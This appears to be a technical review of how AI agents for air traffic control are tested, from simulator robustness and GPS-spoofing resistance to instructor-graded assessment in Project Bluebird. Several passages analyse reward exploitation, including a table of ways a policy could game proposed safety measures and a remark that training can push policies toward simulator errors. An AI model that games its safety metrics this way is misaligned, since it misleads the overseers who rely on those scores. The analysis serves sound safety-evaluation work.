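The X-Plus tests drew their episodes from the same random process as training, so they measure only how well a policy handles the kind of traffic it was trained on. In real sectors, aircraft fly at different speeds, the wind changes, pilots respond late and position reports can be wrong.

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) report in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that British trainee controllers learn a safety standard, ensured separation, which must hold whatever the weather or the pilot's response time.

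### Speed, wind and late turns

The ten inputs of the X-Plus avoidance policy do not include the aircraft's speeds. This does little harm while both aircraft are always the same type at the same level. The table shows how close the two aircraft in the opening section's crossing would pass if the first were instead a slower type and the second immediately turned 10 degrees.

| First aircraft's speed | Second turns left | Second turns right |
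|---|---|---|
| 480 knots | 6.5 NM | 3.6 NM |
| 420 knots | 3.2 NM | 8.2 NM |

The safe turn is now to the right instead of the left, but the policy receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must respond the same way. To distinguish the cases, it would need speed as an input and training traffic with varying speeds.

A steady wind moves both aircraft equally, so it does not change the distance between them if both hold their headings. However, a 50-knot crosswind would push each aircraft 10 NM sideways in 12 minutes, enough to take it from the centreline to the edge of its airway. Wind also changes the separation if only one aircraft corrects for it. If the first aircraft uses its own navigation to stay on its route and the second has a 50-knot tailwind, the left turn that should give 6.5 NM of separation gives about 3.4 NM.

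A late turn by the pilot reduces the margin more gradually, taking about 1 NM off the 6.5 NM separation for each minute of delay. A turn 30 seconds late is still safe, but one 90 seconds late leaves the aircraft just under 5 NM apart.

The learned separation policies discussed here have no published results from tests that vary wind or pilot delay. In 2023, Brittain and colleagues listed delayed actions and weather among the things that simulators would have to model better before deployment. Training can include both. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes a path-following controller trained with gusts, sensor noise, steady winds of 3 to 7 metres per second from any direction, and control delays of up to one simulation step. However, that controller only keeps a single aircraft on its path, so it provides little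 evidence about separation.

### New sectors and denser traffic

Brittain, Yang and Wei's 2020 policy got almost all of its 30 aircraft through without a loss of separation. In *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei (2021) trained the same design in one simple sector, A, then ran it in three more complex ones. Its average score, the number of aircraft out of 30 that avoided a loss of separation, dropped to between 23.5 and 25.7. When aircraft also arrived closer together than in training, the score in sector C fell to 18.8, so more than a third of the aircraft lost separation.

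Guo and colleagues then added a safety module that works at run time and needs no further training. For each decision, it does the following:

1. It makes five copies of the policy's inputs and adds random noise to each, up to a tenth of each input's range.
2. It runs the network five times on each copy, randomly switching off a fifth of the units in two of its layers each time, a technique called dropout.
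3. It draws one action for each copy, in proportion to how often the five runs chose it.
4. It carries out the action that wins a majority vote among the copies.

An action that wins this vote suits a range of similar situations and slightly different networks, so it is less likely to depend on one exact set of numbers. The table shows the average number of aircraft that got through over 50 simulations, without and with the module. The "usual" traffic arrives at the same rate as in training.

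| Sector | Light traffic | Usual traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 27.4 → 27.8 | 24.6 → 27.6 | 22.6 → 26.4 |
| C | 28.0 → 30.0 | 25.7 → 29.8 | 18.8 → 29.2 |
| D | 26.2 → 26.8 | 23.5 → 25.1 | 20.9 → 24.4 |

The module helped in every case, and most in dense traffic, where the policy was weakest. It nearly eliminated losses of separation in sector C, but about five of the 30 aircraft in sector D still lost separation in the usual traffic. In both sectors, either of the module's two parts, the noise or the dropout, did slightly better alone than the two did together. Guo and colleagues designed the noise to deal with sensor errors, but they describe no such errors in the test traffic, so the results show only that the module helps with new layouts and densities.

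Later designs added more variety to the training. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a study of urban air traffic over South Austin, compared policies trained on different numbers of randomly generated traffic schedules. Policies trained on 10 or 15 schedules performed about equally well on familiar and new ones, though their training was noisier and slightly slower. The new schedules still used the same airspace as the training.

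Aziz and Wei also varied the airspace, training aircraft on two routes that crossed at a random angle and testing them in three new layouts. The table gives the total time in loss of separation per episode, in seconds, for their best network. The columns group episodes by the largest number of aircraft present at once.

| Layout | Up to 5 aircraft | 6 to 10 | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119 | 1,120 | 4,060 |
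| Three routes merging | 0.5 | 13 | 79 |
| Merge, then an intersection | 0 | 37 | 215 |

The network did far better in these two new layouts than in the one it had trained on, probably because the new layouts were easier. Every aircraft in them had the same desired speed, 110 knots, while in training the desired speeds ranged from 60 to 120 knots and some routes met almost head-on. Unfamiliar conditions can be easier than those in training, so researchers need to report how the policy does under training conditions as well.

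The third layout, with randomly generated routes, was harder. Time in loss of separation rose from 224 seconds with up to three aircraft to 3,626 seconds with seven or more. Some of that increase comes from the larger number of aircraft pairs, since four aircraft form six pairs and eight form 28. The figure may also be too low, because the simulator could remove an aircraft that had lost separation if the aircraft was able to slow to a stop. None of the layouts had more aircraft than the training episodes, so the study did not test higher densities.

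### Searching for failures

Random tests rarely find rare failures, so adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for them. A search program controls the simulator's random events, such as how another aircraft moves. It receives a reward for making the system under test fail, and the reward is higher when the chain of events is more likely.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the use of a search method of the same name on a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to the collision-avoidance system airliners carry today. The search found several types of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the developers, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) applies the method to learned separation policies. In the same year,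 Brittain and colleagues considered such testing necessary before full deployment.

A stress test can show how a policy fails, but a test that finds no failures does not prove that the policy is safe. The test can find only failures that the simulator can produce.

### False position data

Small drones find their position by GPS and broadcast it to one another. Tall buildings can cause position errors of 10 to 60 metres, and an attacker can transmit a false signal (spoofing). Either can corrupt a drone's information about itself and its neighbours at the same time.

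In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to cope with this. Their simulated drones follow two 10 km routes that cross and later merge, and can change only their speed. Passing within 100 metres counts as a near mid-air collision.

The study's corruption scale, R, is the probability at each one-second step that a false picture Ξ replaces everything the drone observes:

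$$\Xi = S - \kappa \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big)$$

S is the true state, and V is the expected return from S under a policy trained on correct data. The formula moves every input in the direction that lowers V, as far as the limit κ allows: 60 metres along each horizontal axis, 2 metres per second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. Two drones' positions can move in opposite directions, so their relative position can be wrong by up to 170 metres. R therefore measures how often the data are false, not how large the errors are or how many drones have them. At R = 0.35, a drone acts on false data about one second in three.

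An ordinary policy first learns with correct data. A copy of it then continues training with false pictures mixed in, at values of R up to 0.5, while the reward still depends on the true positions. Two extra training terms push the copy to choose the same actions for the true and false pictures, and to stay close to the ordinary policy when the data are correct. With only the first term, near collisions were frequent even with perfect data, and with only the second term, performance got much worse beyond about R = 0.5.

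Each policy ran for 100 episodes at each level of R. The two were about equally safe with correct data. The ordinary policy kept near collisions close to zero until R was about 0.25, after which they rose sharply, to about 18 per episode at R = 0.95. The robust policy kept them close to zero until R was about 0.35 and had about 5 per episode at R = 0.95.

The robust policy is clearly better, but the 35% figure falls within the range of corruption rates used in its training, which went up to 0.5. Only the results above 0.5 are for levels absent from training. The errors are also independent from one second to the next. At R = 0.35, a run of false pictures lasts 1.5 seconds on average, so the drone can soon correct a mistaken speed change. A real attacker may instead shift the reported position gradually away from the true one, so that each report looks plausible. Zongo and colleagues expect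 their policy's advantage to shrink against such persistent errors. They also mention field tests in which 5 to 40% of spoofing attacks succeeded, but that is a share of attacks, so it cannot be compared with R.

The direction of the errors may also matter. An error that lowers the expected return will usually make the traffic look more dangerous than it is, but an attacker might do more harm by making a converging drone look farther away.

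The study compares the robust policy only with the ordinary one. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether their calculated errors work better than adding random noise during training, a much simpler remedy. Their tests also leave out late and missing broadcasts.

### Fleets with different policies

A policy that keeps aircraft apart when they all use it may do worse when other aircraft react differently. In the Dallas simulations by Sharifi and colleagues, each company had ten drones, and any company using a learned policy trained it separately. The table shows the average number of near collisions per episode over 300 test episodes, split into those within a company and those between companies.

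| Drones | Policies | Within a company | Between companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different types | Both rules | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Different types | Both learned | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Different types | One learned, one rules | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Same type | Both rules | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Same type | Both learned | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Same type | One learned, one rules | 0.01 | 0.13 |

When both companies switched from rules to learned policies, near collisions within a company fell by 83 to 90%, but those between companies fell by only 13 to 40%. Learning seems to have improved coordination within companies much more than between them. The mixed pairing, in which one company learned and the other followed rules, may have done best because a policy can adapt more easily to a partner whose rules are fixed.

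When two companies flew identical drones and only one company's drones adapted, that company's missions took 8% longer than when both fleets used rules, while the rule-based fleet's time hardly changed. Sharifi and colleagues also conclude that learned policies favour the company with faster drones, whose missions were about 19% shorter than the other company's. However, the gap was 18% when both companies used rules, so most of it probably comes from the drones themselves.

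Sharifi and colleagues tested each learned policy only with the partner it had trained alongside, so the results do not measure how well it would handle an unfamiliar one. They trained every combination five times from different random starts. Pairing one company's policy from the first run with the other company's policy from the second would test both with unfamiliar partners and require no further training.

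### Checking the simulator

All these results depend on simulated aircraft moving much as real ones do. Project Bluebird checked its simulator, BluebirdDT, against the one at the NATS training college, because instructors were going to use BluebirdDT to assess automated controllers. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues used logs of exercises that trainees completed in Medway, a fictional sector, between November 2024 and June 2025. They gave BluebirdDT the same starting positions, wind and instructions, then compared the two simulators' flight paths.

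Instructors suggested a tolerance of 2.5 NM laterally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically, half the separation minimum in each direction. Errors within this tolerance were unlikely to create or remove a conflict in the exercises.

| Exercise | Trainee sessions | Aircraft within both limits | Mean lateral error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 NM | 0.10 flight levels |
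| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 NM | 0.32 flight levels |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 NM | 0.37 flight levels |

The average errors are small, and the largest average vertical error is 37 feet. But the third exercise had both the smallest average lateral error and the most aircraft outside the limits, so a low average does not rule out large individual errors. The researchers checked those aircraft by hand to confirm that they did not change the conflicts. They had also left out aircraft that received types of instruction BluebirdDT does not yet use.

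This validates BluebirdDT only for replaying ordinary instructions in training exercises. It does not show that BluebirdDT matches real flights, because the college's aircraft are simulated too. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* that the college simulator omits the real uncertainty about aircraft weight and pilot response time. The team also had the college's code to work from, so a close match mainly confirms that they copied it correctly. The X-Plus experiments used a different aircraft performance model, a simplified version of Eurocontrol's BADA, so these error figures do not apply to them directly.

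To represent real flights, Project Bluebird is developing a model that produces a range of possible paths instead of one. Keane and colleagues compared its descents with real ones by Boeing 737-800s. The simulated times to the bottom of the descent would have to shift by 32 seconds on average to match the real distribution. They set no threshold for this figure and do not yet claim to have shown that the simulator as a whole is accurate enough for training and testing automated controllers.

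Replaying trainees' instructions also cannot test situations that trainees never create. The X-Plus avoidance policy gives instructions so often that a long series of small turns could take aircraft into states that appear nowhere in the logs. Training may even steer a policy towards the simulator's errors, since any error that makes a manoeuvre look safer than it is also raises the score. Rare events are missing too. The researchers exclude emergencies from the data on real flights, and the generated scenarios do not yet include dynamic events such as storms, although these are planned.

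Keane and colleagues propose that the simulator should warn an automated controller when traffic moves outside the range of conditions it was built for, so that the controller could hand back control. For testing, they suggest holding back whole sectors or periods of real traffic from training. Testing on either would be much harder than testing on new episodes from the same random process.

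## Assessment by air traffic control instructors

The tests described so far score a policy on measures its designers chose. Project Bluebird also has a test that experienced controllers mark, called Machine Basic Training. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted it from the first course trainees take at the NATS college, over a year of workshops with instructors and working controllers.

### How Machine Basic Training works

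The course for human trainees lasts five months. Trainees study in a classroom and control traffic in about 30 simulated exercises in the Medway sector, giving instructions by voice to staff who play the pilots. Instructors grade them on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors.

Machine Basic Training keeps the first four. "Controlling" covers accurate, timely instructions that bring aircraft to their exits, and "coordination" covers delivering them to the next sector as agreed. The test excludes human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. It also excludes nearly all of communication, because agents send their instructions to the simulator as data. Agents do not negotiate the agreements between sectors, which are fixed in advance. Testers can switch off the wind for agents that cannot handle it.

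Because of these exclusions, the test might be lenient on agents that give frequent instructions. The simulator lets an agent send several instructions at once, and managing the radio frequency is part of communication, which is excluded. An instructor could still mark down fussy control, but none of the 39 criteria fully in scope limits the number of instructions. One policy that might benefit is the X-Plus avoidance policy, which averaged 81 instructions per half hour for two aircraft.

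Developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like and show the results to instructors. The test exercises stay hidden from them, as they do from trainees. An agent controls traffic in three test exercises, each lasting 30 minutes, while an instructor watches. The instructor grades each of four competencies as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, an agent needs a satisfactory rating in all four.

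Instructors do not use a fixed pass mark. They will probably not fail a candidate for a small, isolated error, but they may for a repeated flaw in technique. The X-Plus success rate cannot show whether an error is isolated or part of a repeated flaw.

### Hawk and Falcon

The two agents that took the test, Hawk and Falcon, did not use reinforcement learning. Hawk follows rules that its designers drew from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials. One set of rules resolves conflicts, and another shortens routes and reduces the time aircraft spend below their cruising levels. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts these to find efficient paths that meet the safety and exit requirements.

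*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* reports that Project Bluebird has developed five mature agents using methods that include reinforcement learning. However, test results have been published only for Hawk and Falcon. These results help to show what the usual measures miss, but not how well a learned policy would do. The X-Plus policies could not take the test in their present form because none can both turn aircraft and change their levels.

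The table shows the assessors' final ratings, with "pass" for satisfactory and "fail" for unsatisfactory.

| Agent and date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Falcon's one pass reflects its design, which requires every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Its plans also had to meet safety requirements, but Falcon still failed on safety. Its definition of a safe plan was probably looser than the instructors', so a plan could meet Falcon's requirements without meeting theirs.

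Hawk failed coordination in January because three aircraft missed their exit levels. One missed by enough to involve two other sectors, and the assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to make it circle while it lost height. A count would have recorded only three misses, whereas the assessor also identified the worst one, the sectors it affected and what a controller would have done about it.

The developers then changed Hawk to give more priority to exit levels, identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August every aircraft reached its exit level. The assessor also noted that Hawk used safe initial levels until it had confirmed that aircraft could safely go further.

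It is unclear how much of Hawk's improvement would carry over to new exercises. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues describe only three test exercises, so the August round probably reused the January ones, on which the developers had already received detailed feedback. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show whether it had improved generally or the developers had only corrected particular mistakes.

The August result met three of the four competencies but not safety, and the other three cannot make up for that. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* describes the result as close to a passing grade, which is true only of the number of competencies met.

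### Separation kept but not ensured

Neither agent lost separation in the exercises covered by the published safety comments, but the assessors found situations in which the agents had not ensured it. Falcon's assessor reported several. Hawk's assessor noted six, as well as "one example of an unsafe clearance (with retrospective headings applied)". Carvell, Thomas and colleagues do not specify which round the Hawk comment comes from, but Hawk failed safety in both rounds.

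Neither agent had a loss of separation in these runs. A reward that penalises only actual losses, like the one Carvell and colleagues criticise in the system by Vouros and others, would therefore not have penalised either agent on safety, and further training with it would have had no safety failure in these runs to correct.

The projected-distance reward is closer to the instructors' standard because it penalises a close pass before it happens. However, it uses a single prediction, while the instructors' standard allows for wind and slow pilot responses. At the crossing used throughout, the 10-degree left turn receives only a small penalty because its predicted pass is 6.5 NM, but the tailwind from the previous section would reduce that to about 3.4 NM. An instructor could reasonably record the turn as a failure to ensure separation, even though the policy had nearly eliminated its penalty.

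Kent and colleagues come closer still with Agent Mallard, whose safety checks cover different winds and late pilot responses. They plan to put Mallard through Machine Basic Training, which would show whether instructors accept those checks as a definition of ensured separation.

The comment about "retrospective headings" probably means that Hawk gave an instruction that was unsafe by itself, such as a climb, and then made it safe with turns. If the turns followed at the next radar update, the danger lasted six seconds. In X-Plus, one step on a collision course at a distance of 40 NM adds about 1.5 points to the weighted penalty, slightly less than the full damping penalty for a single turn. The order matters much more to an instructor, because the aircraft would be left in conflict if the frequency were blocked after the first instruction. A sum of step penalties mostly measures how long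 a danger lasted, while the instructor also judges whether the controller should have created it.

### Agreement between instructors

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 scenarios, to check whether the grades depended mainly on who gave them. The scenarios lasted about 30 minutes each, and some were controlled by trainees and others by agents.

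The researchers measured agreement between instructors in several ways. Spearman's rho compares how two instructors rank the same runs. It averaged 0.59, where 1 means identical order and 0 means unrelated rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Agreement was clearly lower when the researchers repeatedly shuffled each scenario's scores at random.

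The two figures are almost the same piece of evidence. For m instructors who all rank the same runs, the average rho follows from W:

$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1}$$

With seven instructors, a W of 0.64 corresponds to an average rho of 0.58 between pairs of instructors. Unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.14 rather than 0, so 0.64 makes the agreement look slightly stronger than it is.

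This is moderate agreement between individuals, and an average over several instructors would be more dependable. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings as

$$\frac{k\,\bar{\rho}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

which gives 0.59 for one instructor, 0.81 for three and 0.91 for seven. The test procedure uses one instructor per run, so the grade for a single run depends noticeably on who was watching. Three runs and the assessor's review should reduce this dependence, especially if a different instructor watches each run.

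Rankings also don't reflect how strictly each instructor grades. Two instructors can put the runs in the same order even if one always grades a level lower, and that difference could decide whether an agent passes. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues also calculated a form of intraclass correlation that accounts for strictness, and report similar results. They do not report how often two assessors would reach the same final verdict.

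The instructors were as consistent in assessing agents as in assessing trainees, which supports using the method for software. Their consistency does not rule out bias, because instructors who all distrusted an unfamiliar technique would all mark it down.

### Familiar technique, few runs and cost

The January results give some reason to suspect such a preference. Hawk scored better than Falcon for controlling in the individual runs, although both failed overall. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues explain that Hawk's expert-informed rules produce recognisable techniques, while Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones.

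Instructors have some reason to prefer familiar techniques. A human who may have to take over needs to understand the traffic quickly, and orderly patterns are easier to check. But instructors could also mark down an unusual solution that is just as safe. To test for this, they could grade runs without knowing who or what controlled them, and researchers could compare the grades with fuel use and measured safety margins. If unusual runs scored lower than conventional ones with equal safety margins, that would suggest the instructors were favoring a familiar style.

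Three exercises are enough to reveal a failure that an agent makes repeatedly, but not a rare one. An agent that lost separation in 60% of exercises would have a 6% chance of completing three without a loss. If Hawk's six failures to ensure separation all came from one round, they occurred once every 15 minutes on average, which is too often to attribute to chance.

Assessing more runs would take more of the instructors' time. The agreement study alone required at least 66 hours of watching. Watching the 3,000 loss-free episodes needed to show that losses occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes would take one instructor 1,500 hours. Grading every episode of the X-Plus avoidance training would take about 53,000 hours, so instructors cannot supply the reward directly. They can assess a small sample and help improve the automatic measures that cover the rest.

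The exercises are proprietary, so NATS does not publish them. This stops developers from training on them, but it also prevents outside researchers from judging how difficult they are or using them to compare their own agents. There is no published human baseline either. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues write that trainees should get mostly full marks, but do not report how a group of trainees scored on the same exercises.

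Kent and colleagues plan to compare Mallard with human controllers on matched scenarios. NATS now also assesses recruitment candidates on an adapted version of Bluebird's digital twin, which could provide another comparison.

Hand-written exercises may also leave out situations that arise in real traffic. Aerospace America describes a planned 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time aircraft positions and trajectories.

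### Turning comments into criteria and rewards

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues want to use instructors' feedback to develop numerical objectives and rewards. Agents would train with a proposed reward, instructors would watch the resulting behaviour, and designers would revise the reward where the behaviour was wrong. The digital twin already provides reinforcement learning objectives designed to guide training and resist exploitation. The team still considers expert assessment necessary because its automatic metrics do not fully capture whether an agent's intentions were appropriate.

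The table gives illustrative ways to turn the published comments into measures, with a weakness that a policy might exploit in each.

| Assessor's comment | Possible measure | Possible exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Separation not ensured | Time during which aircraft would lose separation without further instructions, in any of several winds or with a late pilot response | Keeping aircraft much farther apart than necessary |
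| Unsafe clearance, with headings applied afterwards | Number of instructions that were unsafe when given | Leaving a conflict alone instead of acting |
| Exit level missed, with other sectors involved | Height error at the exit, plus a penalty for each extra sector affected | Descending aircraft far too early |
| Plans not fully developed | Time between a conflict becoming predictable and the instruction that resolves it | Turning aircraft for doubtful conflicts |

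The second measure would be dangerous on its own, because a policy that never gave an instruction would score perfectly. Combining it with the first prevents this, because an unresolved conflict would keep adding to the penalty.

Some of these measures may work better as test criteria than as rewards. Simulating 15 minutes ahead under five sets of conditions takes 750 simulator steps. Doing this at every training step would slow training greatly, but it is more practical in a few thousand test episodes. Designers could train with the simpler projected-distance reward and use the longer simulation only for testing.

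Before relying on a measure, researchers could calculate it for the 19 scenarios that instructors have already graded and check whether it ranks them in a similar order to the instructors' grades. The result would be imprecise, because a correlation of 0.6 from 19 runs has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.8. The college has much more material, because the recordings used to check the digital twin include 32 trainee runs of each of the 31 practice exercises, almost 1,000 in all. Instructors routinely grade practice exercises, so if NATS can match the grades to the recordings, it could test proposed measures without asking instructors to watch anything new.

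Instructors may also recognise good control without being able to state a rule for it. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this problem for fast jets. Experts choose the better flight path in each pair they are shown, and an algorithm builds a reward that explains their choices. An agent trained with that reward produces new flight paths, and the process repeats until the results stabilise.

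The reward is a tree of simple tests, so people can read it. For air traffic, one test might check whether separation would hold without further instructions, and the next whether each aircraft would reach its exit level. Each path through the tree would end in a score. An instructor could then object to a particular test or score, which would be much harder if the reward were a neural network.

In experiments, reward trees were competitive with neural networks, but the preferences were synthetic. Real instructors are less consistent, as the agreement study confirms. As future work, *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) proposes learning a separate reward for each expert to reveal biases and inconsistencies. For Machine Basic Training, this could show whether one instructor gives more weight to familiar manoeuvres than another does.

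The final test of a policy trained on instructors' judgements should use different instructors and new exercises. Otherwise, a high grade might show only that the policy had learned its graders' preferences.

### Open environments and the public competition

Outside researchers cannot use the hidden NATS exercises, but Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* gives them an open-source version of the simulator. It includes a radar display, training environments for one or several agents, and an interface that programs in any language can use. The training package lists five sectors: X, Y, I, X-Plus and Springfield.

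Carvell, Thomas and colleagues promised an open sector of similar fidelity to Medway, with both hand-designed and automatically generated test scenarios. Springfield may be that sector, though Project Bluebird only names it in the package description. Open exercises would let different teams compare automatic measures under the same conditions. Machine Basic Training also requires qualified people to watch the runs and write reports, so open exercises alone would not reproduce it.

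Project Bluebird is also running a public competition for agent developers, the AI(r) Traffic Controller Challenge. The project's main software page links to setup instructions but lists no scoring rules, dates or results, and no results appear to have been published elsewhere as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether the competition rewards ensured separation or how it weighs safety against efficiency and the number of instructions.

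The scoring rules will strongly influence what entrants build. If the competition measured safety only by losses of separation, Falcon's January runs would have received a perfect safety score despite the assessor's concerns. One option would be to use automatic measures to choose ten finalists, then have three instructors each watch three half-hour runs per finalist. That would take 45 hours of instructor time, less than the agreement study.
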